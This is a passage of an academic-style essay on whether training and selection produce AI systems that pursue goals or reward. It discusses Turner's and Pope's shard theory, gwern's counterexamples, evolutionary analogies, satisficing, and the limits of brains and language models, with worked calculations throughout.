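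Suppose the robot can either pick up a piece of rubbish or drive on. The policy gives each action a score, or logit, and the two logits start equal, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot picks up the rubbish, and its trainer presses the button, which delivers a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, Williams's rule raises the logit of the chosen action by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 and lowers the other by the same amount. The reward is only a multiplier in this update, which doesn't require the policy to represent the reward, the button or the trainer.

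In a simple model of a network, the logit is a weighted sum of features the network can detect, each of which is 1 if active and 0 if not. The same update then adds 0.05 to the weight of every active feature. If the robot detected rubbish, the link from detecting rubbish to picking it up gets stronger. If it also had an active feature for "this will bring reward", that feature's link to picking up gets stronger by the same amount, and the robot becomes slightly more of a reward optimiser. If it had no such feature, the update had no such link to strengthen. Turner gives the human example of eating a slice of pizza. The taste reinforces whatever led to eating it, which may be the thought of seeing friends or the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and only sometimes the thought that eating pizza will be rewarding.

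If the room has blue walls, the weight on blue walls grows by 0.05 as well. Turner therefore asks those who expect early training to build a concern with reward to explain why that is more likely than a concern with blue walls. One answer is that reward comes with every task, whereas blue walls belong to one room. If the robot trains on a hundred different tasks, the weight on rubbish grows only on tasks that involve rubbish, but a weight on expected reward could grow on all hundred. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking in this way, but adds that it selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

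Turner argues that selecting for high reward gives us no reason to expect agents that seek it, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one in the building, training selects equally for reaching red things. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they would also imply that a person must cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. The theorems assume that the learner explores everything, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

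Turner also argues that an intelligent robot would leave the button alone. If it cares about rubbish, it can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then stop clearing rubbish. This may be right, but it assumes that the robot already has a goal and acts to protect it. In this part of the essay, Turner therefore agrees with the first view that training produces goals, but disagrees about which goals it produces.

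The human evidence is mixed, by Turner's own account. People usually don't devote their lives to stimulating their reward circuitry. But Turner guesses that most would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating it than eat it without the pleasure. Turner expects intelligent trained agents to have a similar, fairly weak interest in reward alongside their other aims.

The essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it was also too strong. Turner withdrew it in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradient methods in general. The safer claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation. The weighted sum above doesn't show the difference between these claims because its features are fixed, whereas an update to a deep network can also change what the features detect.

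### Drives that depend on context

If each reward strengthens particular responses to particular situations, many rewards should produce a collection of drives, each with its own triggers. Turner and the AI researcher Quintin Pope call these drives "shards" and their account of how they form "shard theory". *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. In time these thoughts become a lasting influence on the person's decisions, mainly in situations that involve friends.

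A shard can become quite sophisticated. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around searching for it, and then to model where it might be. By then the baby is doing something like planning how to get juice.

A cleaning robot of this kind would have one drive that responds to rubbish and another that responds to a low battery. While either drive was active, the robot could be goal-directed, pursuing that drive's outcome by different routes and around obstacles, without having an overall ranking of clean floors against full batteries. Which drive prevails might depend on whether the rubbish or the charger is in view. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, introduced its interview with Pope by contrasting "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated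 desires". The pressure towards coherence that Grace describes would presumably act on such a mixture, and might leave the robot with the same drives but fewer conflicts between them.

Tooby and Cosmides think that selection built many specialised mechanisms into the human mind, whereas Pope and Turner's shard theory holds that it supplied crude reward circuitry, from which people learn most of what they value. Critics have called this a return to the blank slate, and point to twin studies in which genes account for part of the variation in people's psychological traits. Those studies count against a theory in which genes make no difference, but Pope and Turner could reply that genes affect values through the reward circuitry. A more basic difficulty is that the theory began without a mathematical definition of a shard. Without one, it is hard to say which part of a network would count as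 a shard, or what finding would refute the theory.

### Systems that do optimise reward

Turner's argument is weakest for model-based systems, which predict the results of their actions and choose the action with the best predicted result. In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment. These methods include Williams's rule and PPO, a later refinement that developers have often used to train language models.

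The writer who publishes as gwern thinks that the claim fails on both sides of this line. On the model-based side, the example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. At each step of its search, it tries the move a in position s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond that move, and u is a bonus for moves it has hardly explored. A neural network estimates the value of unfinished positions, but when the search reaches the end of a game it uses the actual result. With enough search, the actual results outweigh any errors in the estimates. Gwern notes that such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

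Turner replied that the learned estimates could be tracking something that merely correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. If most of the program's strength came from searching over the reward itself, Turner would agree that reward was the target. So they disagree here about how much of the program's strength comes from search, which depends on the position and on how much time the program has. In endgames short enough to search completely, gwern is clearly right.

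In a model-free example from gwern, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network without any input learns by Williams's rule to pull the left lever. If the engineers then stop training and move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. They next use the same rule to train a network that has a memory and sees its past rewards, and they switch the rewarded lever from time to time. This network learns to detect a switch and changes levers after perhaps five failures, even when its weights are no longer changing. Model-free training has thus produced a policy that infers which lever gives the reward and pulls it.

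This refutes any claim that model-free training cannot produce reward-tracking behaviour. It's less clear that the second network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because pulling the lever that gives reward is the whole task, and there is no way to offer the network reward without the task. The two networks had the same update rule but differed in what they could observe and in how much the environment varied. Experiments on language models are therefore needed to find out whether they come to seek reward.

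### Humans, contraception and genetic fitness

Turner and Yudkowsky both argue that evolution selected for inclusive fitness but did not produce people who pursue it. Yudkowsky cites contraception as evidence. Dawkins had made the biological part of this argument decades earlier. When critics asked how selfish genes could explain contraception or adoption, he answered that the animal in question now lives in an environment radically different from the one that shaped it, and that looking for the adaptive value of such behaviour is a mistake.

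The writer Kaj Sotala considers it misleading shorthand to say that evolution optimises for fitness. On his account, selection acts on particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines a breeder who wants pale moths and starts with 100 peppered moths, in which the allele (gene variant) for lightness makes up 60 per cent of the copies of the gene. The breeder uses all 36 moths with two copies of the light allele, 36 of the 48 with one copy and 8 of the 16 with none. If each of these moths contributes 100 sex cells, the 120 original copies of the light allele become 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the 80 copies of the dark allele become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light allele's share rises to 67.5 per cent. The breeder was optimising for pale moths, and it would be odd to say he was optimising for fitness, which only measures how strongly he favoured them.

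In the wild, the favoured trait can also change. Selection favoured dark moths when soot from English factories made them harder for birds to see, then favoured light moths again when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that humans never had one constant target to miss.

A critic replied that the breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in nature selection favours whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. Selection favoured survival and reproduction in both the light phase and the dark phase. Similarly, when reinforcement learning trains an agent against other agents, a tactic that wins early may lose later, but we still say that training selects for winning. The critic's argument seems stronger than Sotala's. Sotala shows that "evolution optimises for fitness" is loose wording, but not that selection lacked a consistent direction.

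How we measure fitness still matters. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that fitness is a property of a design, not the number of children an individual happens to have, so one childless couple is not evidence either way. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* warns against measuring fitness by counting DNA molecules. Cells could easily make spare copies of their DNA, but doing so would lower fitness, because selection acts on inherited differences between organisms. People who have no interest in stockpiling their own DNA are therefore not neglecting anything that evolution selected for.

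Sotala's other reply is that humans still have the drives evolution gave them, including the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them. Sex alone was never enough to pass on genes, because a neglected baby dies. Limiting family size is not new either. Among the Ache, who foraged in Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children, and anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Foragers want few children because they have to carry them, while farmers, whose children can work, want more. Small modern families may therefore result from the old drives responding to new circumstances, much as they always did. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which only 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children.

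His critic accepts nearly all of this, but argues that the same drives that used to lead to surviving offspring now do so much less reliably, as birth rates below replacement suggest. In response, Sotala agrees that a behaviour, once it exists, will continue even where it no longer serves the purpose it was selected for. But he denies that the human case gives us reason to expect behaviour unrecognisably far from the original target.

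Contraception shows that a system selected for X need not pursue X, but a single counterexample cannot establish how often or by how much the two diverge. Sotala's evidence concerns how well drives survive a change of environment. That evidence is reassuring if training has taught a robot to care about clean floors, but worrying if the robot has learned to care about whatever its trainer sees.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, doubts that the comparison with evolution tells us anything about AI. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever kept its behaviour acceptable.) Each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, almost all of which is lost when the animals die, and selection then slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Evolution thus acts on the genes that set up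 a brain's learning, whereas AI training adjusts the policy itself. Pope regards learning within a lifetime as the closer parallel. Modern people also differ from an AI out of distribution, because they have learned from infancy in the modern world, whereas the AI meets something new after its training has ended.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls this account misleading about evolutionary history. Young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from adults, so some learning does outlive the learner. Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, instead objects to the inference. He argues that explaining why something happened in one case does not make that case worthless as evidence about others, and that few arguments from comparable cases would meet such a standard. This is fair, but Pope's distinction still makes the human case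 weaker evidence. It suggests looking first at what people come to value through reward in their own lives, where Turner's evidence was mixed.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues from the size of the human population that intelligence enormously increased human fitness. It adds that if intelligent minds commonly diverged from what they were selected for, we should find traces of species that became intelligent and then died out. But a large population can result from drives without anyone pursuing fitness, so it is weak evidence of which goal people pursue. A single technological species is also a very small sample.

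Humans are also a limited guide to language models because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to attach a desire to. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue on this dispute, mentions in passing that nobody had heard of DNA before the nineteenth century. A language model may have read a great deal about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner's 2022 essay explicitly leaves the effect of such pretraining unanalysed.

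## The view that limits of substrate and search keep goal-directedness partial

A robot that really does look for its charger still has to decide how long to look. Driving into every room drains the battery, and planning the shortest route takes time. On the third view, limits like these keep every physical system from pursuing a goal completely, however strongly selection or training favours it. The idea began as a criticism of economic theory in research on human decisions.

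### Satisficing

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that a fully rational chooser must know what each option could lead to, put a value on every outcome, rank these values consistently, and often attach probabilities to the outcomes. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity.

Simon proposed that people instead divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and take the first option that promises a satisfactory outcome. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as their aspiration level and accept the first offer that reaches it. Simon later named this procedure satisficing. It can greatly reduce the search. Eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ sequences. Simon tried two such positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best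 move, and had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also keep the same standard and look for more options, and Simon calls an organism more persistent the more it does this. On his account, persistence in pursuing an outcome is a matter of degree and depends on how an organism responds to failure.

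Satisficing also works for people who have no single scale of value. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. This person's preferences can be incomplete, like those of the person in Thornley's example who chooses between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

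### When "good enough" is optimal

Satisficing sounds like a compromise, but it can be the best policy once searching has a price. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a given brain as

h* = arg max over h of [ E(u(result)) − E(cost) ]

Here h ranges over the heuristics the brain can run, u is the value of the result, and the cost covers the time and mental effort the heuristic uses. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have already solved this equation, at least approximately, for most everyday decisions, so people don't have to spend effort solving it in their heads.

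Suppose that offers for a house arrive one at a time, that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that waiting for another offer costs c. The seller can wait as long as she likes but can't go back to an offer she has refused. If she holds an offer of t, one more look would improve on it by an average of

∫ₜ¹ (x − t) dx = (1 − t)² / 2

Looking again is worthwhile only while this gain exceeds c, so the best rule is to accept the first offer above

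t* = 1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. Some possible rules then have the following average results:

| Rule | Price | Cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Take the first offer above 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Take the first offer above 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Take the first offer above 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Collect six offers and take the highest | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

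The last rule works best when the seller collects six offers. It has the advantage of assuming that buyers will wait while the seller compares their offers, but it still does worse than accepting the first offer that is good enough.

Simon worked out a more general version, in which the distribution of offers can change from day to day. The lowest price worth accepting is what the seller can expect to make by refusing and carrying on as well as possible. This is why 0.8 is both the best threshold and the net result of using it. But Simon concluded that a seller needs nearly complete information about future offers to find the right threshold. Real sellers start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust. Organisms in general don't know how much time and effort further searching will take.

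A satisficer in Simon's sense and an optimal seller may therefore follow the same kind of rule with different thresholds. This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is optimal for certain problems where information is costly. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, reports that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, which economists call risk. A seller who knows the odds can calculate the threshold of 0.8, and loses money by settling on 0.6 because it feels satisfactory.

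### Three meanings of "imperfect"

If a seller accepts 0.82 when the next buyer would have paid 0.97, an observer might call this imperfect optimisation, but the phrase could mean at least three things.

The seller's choice may have been optimal under constraints. If she used the threshold of 0.8, she did as well on average as anyone could with the same information and search cost, and the missed offer was bad luck.

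The seller may instead be stuck below the constrained optimum, pursuing a good price without having found the best way to get it. With a threshold of 0.6, she also accepts 0.82, but makes only 0.75 on average. A threshold of 0.8 would have brought her an average of 0.80, even after the extra cost of looking.

Or she may not be pursuing any one goal. Perhaps she refused a high offer on Monday because the buyer was rude, took 0.82 on Tuesday because she was tired of visitors, and would have kept the house if it had rained. In that case no threshold would describe her choices, because they don't depend on any single quantity.

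We cannot distinguish these cases from one sale, but we might if the cost of looking changed. If c falls to 0.005, the optimal threshold rises to 0.9, and a seller who is optimal under constraints will move to it. A seller who is stuck at 0.6 may stay there or adjust by the wrong amount, while the third seller's choices will still depend on manners and weather. Only the third case casts doubt on whether the seller has a goal at all, because the other two concern how completely she achieves it.

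Erratic behaviour alone does not show that a goal is missing. Suppose exactly one of two levers gives a reward on each trial, and 70 per cent of the time it is the left one. Always pulling the left lever would succeed on 70 per cent of trials. People and other animals usually pull it on only about 70 per cent of trials, so they succeed on only 58 per cent. Lieder and Griffiths describe work by Edward Vul and colleagues, who asked how many mental simulations before each choice would earn a decision-maker the most reward per unit of time. Someone who imagines a single trial and pulls whichever lever gave the reward in it will produce exactly this pattern. Imagining three trials and going with the majority raises the success rate only to about 61 per cent. If each simulation takes more than about 3 per cent as long as the rest of the trial, the extra two reduce the reward earned per unit of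 time.

Explanations of this kind can be too easy to find. Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers whose model fails to match human behaviour to revise their assumptions about the mind's limits and try again. With enough revisions, almost any behaviour might look optimal under some constraint. A good fit is therefore convincing only if there is independent evidence for the constraint, such as a measurement of how long a mental operation takes. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They do not expect people to reach even the constrained optimum, because the processes that adapt the mind are also limited.

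### The limits of brains

Energy and signal speed both constrain brains, and both are easy to measure. An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and every signal uses some of that energy. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second and the thinnest at about one, so crossing ten centimetres takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. A calculation that needs twenty successive crossings along the thinnest fibres takes two seconds. An animal with a hawk above it may not have that long, and a crude rule it can apply immediately will serve it better.

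Neurons are also noisy, responding a little differently each time to the same input. A brain can average the noise out, but halving the typical error takes four times as many independent samples. In a common model of decisions based on noisy evidence, the brain keeps a running total of the evidence for one answer over another and stops when the total reaches a threshold. This resembles satisficing, with evidence in place of offers. Lieder and Griffiths report that the procedure reaches any required accuracy in the shortest possible time if the threshold is right. In experiments, people judging which way dots were moving collected more evidence than would have earned them the most reward. If the researchers correctly accounted for everything that collecting evidence requires, these people stayed below the constrained optimum.

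Another limit concerns how much evolution can specify. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls it the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram takes

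10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it specified nothing else. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per connection, and the brain still needs over 16,000 times more information than the genome could supply. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* does have room for its wiring diagram, which takes some 60,000 bits to describe 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

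In larger brains, the genome has to specify rules for growing connections instead of the connections themselves. Selection can favour one rule over another, but it cannot tune individual connections in a human brain to the values that would best serve fitness, so the wiring inevitably falls short of the best possible.

The shortfall need not affect goals in particular. Zador points out that a short rule can specify a very complicated network, for example "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game. A small genome could therefore favour a general procedure that works out the details later, as Hubinger and colleagues also argued. The size of the human genome is not a fixed limit, since the marbled lungfish's is more than forty times larger, but even a genome that size would be about 15,000 times too small to encode a human wiring diagram. Zador suggests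 that the bottleneck may be useful because it favours wiring rules that generalise.

A short life adds a further constraint. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, and a rival that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the species with the inborn behaviour wins, because more of its young survive the first month and they can breed sooner. The inborn behaviour is optimal under these constraints, but the learners could win if they became better adults than their rivals, as they may where the environment changes quickly.

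### The limits of language models

Language models have different limits. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the usual design, the transformer, passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a puzzle takes 300 steps, each of which depends on the one before and needs at least one layer. The model cannot finish the puzzle before it writes its next token. But if it writes down each intermediate result, every new token brings another pass through all the layers. Longer reasoning can therefore get around the limit, but it takes more time and adds more chances to make a mistake.

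A model can also use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the original instructions or the record of a failed attempt may drop out of this window. Developers can let the model keep notes in files or a database, but this helps only if the model writes down what it will need and later looks it up.

Finally, the network outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and a program usually draws one at random. Two runs that start from the same request can therefore diverge at a single word. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, note that such variation usually accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. Suppose each step has a one in a thousand chance of sending the run off course. Without correction, about 37 per cent of runs are still on course after 1,000 steps. If the model corrects nine in ten of these errors,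 the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Correcting errors is a form of persistence, one of the two marks of goal-directedness, so this substrate makes goal-directedness both harder to achieve and more valuable.

Averaging several answers also makes a model's output more consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. This method doesn't work for actions the model can't undo and retry, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

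Random sampling is the least fundamental of these limits. Developers can make a language model always choose the most probable token, which removes that source of variation but leaves any error in the probabilities. They can also enlarge the context window or allow longer reasoning, whereas an animal cannot speed up its neurons. The optimal behaviour for a model under its constraints may therefore change within a year.

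### Whether large networks resist becoming optimisers

These limits restrict how well a system can pursue a goal. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues more radically that a large network is unlikely to pursue a single goal in the first place. He observes that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on behaviour, and it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex.

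Hägele and colleagues put this in terms of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to some rule. A language model's state is roughly the text so far together with the network's internal activity, and each new token changes that state. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose changes of state keep improving some fixed score. Hägele and colleagues state that optimisers have measure zero among all dynamical systems, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible systems, just as a line takes up no area in a square. On this view, a system picked at random has zero probability of being an optimiser.

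In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state. They do not derive this, but a simple case makes it plausible. If d yes-or-no features describe the state, there are 2^d possible states, and the system has to move in the right direction from each. Ten features give 1,024 constraints, and thirty give more than a billion. Hägele and colleagues offer the argument as a possible reason for the inconsistent errors they measured in language models, but say they did not test the mechanism.

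A critical essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), answers the claim that optimisers have measure zero with a reply written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Claude argues that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet training produces both. Training is a directed search, so the chance of finding an optimiser at random is irrelevant. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this description and replied that it supports the original argument, since almost every interesting property of a dynamical system takes hard work to obtain. But this weakens the argument considerably, because if goal-directedness is no harder to train than grammar, there is no special reason here to expect it to stay partial.

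Sohl-Dickstein leaves open how a powerful but imperfect system will fail. Developers work hard to make their models fail less often, but according to Sohl-Dickstein they do little to influence whether the remaining failures all lead toward the same outcome. A model might therefore learn what its training rewards before it learns to pursue goals reliably, or the reverse, and counting possible systems cannot show which.

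The number of constraints is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a single rule can satisfy all of them. For example, a system's state might be a list of d numbers, and its goal might be to bring them all to zero. The rule "multiply every number by 0.9" makes progress from every starting point, however large d is, and has one adjustable parameter. Similarly, the rule "take the open passage" works in a billion layouts of the robot's building. The exponential growth is a serious obstacle only in environments where the right moves have no such pattern for training to find.

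Training also only has to constrain the behaviour that matters for the task. Thirty features might describe the robot's surroundings, including the colour of the walls and the hum of the lights, while only three affect the route to the charger. If the robot learns to ignore the rest, it needs to get eight cases right instead of a billion. Hägele and colleagues could reply that more features matter as a system takes on more kinds of work, since they expect a model's range of states and actions to grow with its abilities.

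This objection limits what defenders of the first view can claim, however. If training constrains only what matters for its tasks, it may not determine how a system behaves in other situations. A robot might find its charger from anywhere in the building where it trained, but wander aimlessly in the car park outside. The objection therefore makes it plausible that training can produce goal-directed behaviour in familiar situations, but gives no assurance that the behaviour will continue elsewhere.

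Even if intelligent systems become less coherent, they may become better at achieving their goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability still rises from 8 to 40. Sohl-Dickstein also allows that a sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people may do when they set up an organisation with a mission.

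## When a complex environment favours goals and when it favours simple rules

The limits of a brain or a network determine how hard it is to pursue a goal, and the environment determines whether the effort is worthwhile. Even when somebody keeps moving the robot's charger, a simple routine that saves the battery may do better than a search if the building is so confusing that searching seldom works.

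In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the environmental complexity thesis, which says that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. A complex environment, in his sense, is one that can be in many different states. For cognition to help, the differences have to matter to the organism (the ripples on a pond never repeat, but a frog can ignore them), and the organism needs cues that are reliable enough to tell the states apart. The thesis doesn't by itself imply that complexity favours goals, because an animal could also cope with a varied environment with a fixed response to every cue.

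### Preferences instead of fixed responses

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, explains why selection might favour something more flexible. He considers an individual that chooses repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds (a two-armed bandit). Each gamble yields consumption, such as food, and the rate of consumption determines how fast offspring arrive. If the odds change too often for selection to favour one gamble, a fixed response will often be wrong. Robson shows that an individual can adapt to any odds with a simple rule of thumb if it has a utility function that scores each rate of consumption by the offspring it tends to bring. The individual doesn't need beliefs about probabilities to follow this rule. Conversely, an individual following any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must choose as if it had this utility function.

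The converse is about behaviour, not mechanism. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* explains that economists use utility maximisation as a mathematical description of choices and do not take it literally. The description is still less empty here than in Shah's example of the twitching robot, because a single utility function over consumption has to fit the choices under every possible set of odds. Real animals can also come close to optimal performance. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) cites a bandit experiment in which great tits came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

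Preferences can also be cheaper to build than a list of responses. Suppose an animal meets N foods, two at a time. A list must name the better food in each of N(N − 1)/2 pairs, at a cost of d per pair. Alternatively, the animal could have a utility for each food, at a cost of c each, and some machinery for comparing them, at a fixed cost of C. In Robson's comparison, preferences are cheaper when

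C + cN < dN(N − 1)/2

If c and d are both 1 and C is 1,000, preferences have a lower total than the list from 47 foods upwards. With 100 foods, the totals are 1,100 for preferences and 4,950 for the list. This advantage depends on fitness ranking the foods consistently, since otherwise one number per food is not enough.

### Reasoning from means to ends

An animal with preferences may still be unable to work out new ways of satisfying them. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, the philosopher David Papineau describes a creature he calls "unthinking", which has inborn or learned links between what it senses in its present surroundings and how it behaves. For example, it shakes a certain kind of tree when hungry, because this brings down fruit, and throws things at bears, because this drives them off. If a bear approaches when there is nothing to throw, the creature can't work out that it should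 shake the tree to get ammunition. Each link contains information about what leads to what, but the creature can't combine the information from different links.

Papineau reserves the term "means-end reasoning" for a mechanism that combines such information and uses it to select behaviour. A creature with this mechanism can infer that an action will have a certain result even if neither it nor its ancestors ever saw that happen. Humans can do this, since they knew in advance that a rocket of a certain design would reach the moon. Papineau leaves open whether any other animal can. He also suspects that much human behaviour is unthinking, and describes means-end reasoning as an addition to an older system.

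Papineau thinks culture or language alone could not have produced this attachment, because reasoning affects behaviour only if it can create new dispositions to act. In his view, some biological change must have given reasoning that power.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny emphasises the complexity that other organisms create. Prey hide and rivals bluff, so an animal that relies on a single cue is easy to deceive. It will do better if it can recognise the same thing by several cues and store information without tying it to one response. Means-end reasoning needs information of this kind. But Sterelny treats the evolution of preferences as a separate problem, because an animal could know a lot about its surroundings and still act on a few drives.

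### When planning pays

A simple inequality, with invented numbers, illustrates how complexity can work in both directions. Compare an animal that plans with one that follows fixed rules, and suppose that they do equally well in familiar situations. A share p of situations are new. In these, the planner earns v on average and the rule-follower earns q. Planning costs c per situation, whether or not the situation is new. The planner then does better overall if

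p(v − q) > c

With v = 0.8, q = 0.3 and c = 0.1, planning does better than a simple rule once more than 20 per cent of situations are new. In a world that is harder to model, plans fail more often and take more effort. If this lowers v to 0.5 and raises c to 0.15, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

A single change in the environment can affect both sides of the inequality. Suppose it doubles the share of new situations from 0.3 to 0.6, but also makes the world harder to model in the way just described. Before the change, planning gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 against an overhead of 0.1. Afterwards, it gains 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 against an overhead of 0.15, so the rule-follower does better even though it meets twice as many situations that its rules don't fit. To predict whether complexity will favour goals, we therefore need to know how much of it a planner can anticipate.

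The result changes if the animal can reserve planning for new situations. It then incurs c only in those situations, so planning is worthwhile whenever v − q exceeds c, however rare they are. Both sets of numbers meet this condition. The calculation leaves out the resources needed to maintain the machinery for planning and to recognise new situations. If those are small, selection should favour habits supplemented by some planning, which is close to Papineau's picture of human beings.

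### Wanting food and not only offspring

An animal that models the world badly may also benefit from wanting things other than offspring. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) list food, sex, prestige and body temperature among our innate wants, and ask why we care about anything other than offspring.

One reason is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give the example of two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the reverse probabilities. An individual tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more, or picks at random if they tie. It will commit to B a third of the time, and its chosen option will produce 1.56 offspring on average. An individual with an inborn preference for A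 will average 1.67. That preference draws on the experience of many ancestors, which no individual could gather in one lifetime.

Robson compares such wants to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not follow most lines of play to the end, so it had to score the pieces and positions as far ahead as it could calculate. Captured pieces are a usable guide to winning, although capturing them is not the aim of chess.

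Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a more general explanation. In their model, an animal decides whether to eat something, and success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Let Δ be the true difference that eating makes to the chance of success, and δ the animal's estimate of it. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has a direct utility of y, so the animal eats if δ + y is greater than zero. They show that the best value of y satisfies

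E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

So whenever the animal is exactly undecided, eating and not eating should be equally good on average. If its estimates are accurate, the best y is zero and it needs no taste for food. It will eat because it understands what eating does for its reproduction. A taste for food becomes useful when the animal's estimates are wrong in the cases where it is undecided.

In one of their examples, the chance of success after eating can be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it correctly. The chance without eating is always one in three, but the animal's impression of it is random. With no taste for food, the animal succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best taste for food, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5 per cent. With perfect information the animal would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste for food makes up for part of what it loses through poor information.

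On this account, the strength of a want depends on what the animal fails to understand, and may be a poor guide to how much the wanted thing contributes to fitness. An animal that wants sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate want for courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Someone who wrongly believes that a swamp is safe may cross it many times without seeing a snake and then die from the first bite, whereas someone who is wrong about a mushroom is more likely to get sick, survive and avoid it in future. Fear is therefore more useful where experience would correct a mistaken belief too late.

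The same reasoning could explain why people want status, since its effects on reproduction are hard to trace. But the paper's main examples are food and sex, and Robson thought in 2001 that nobody had yet definitively explained why people care about status.

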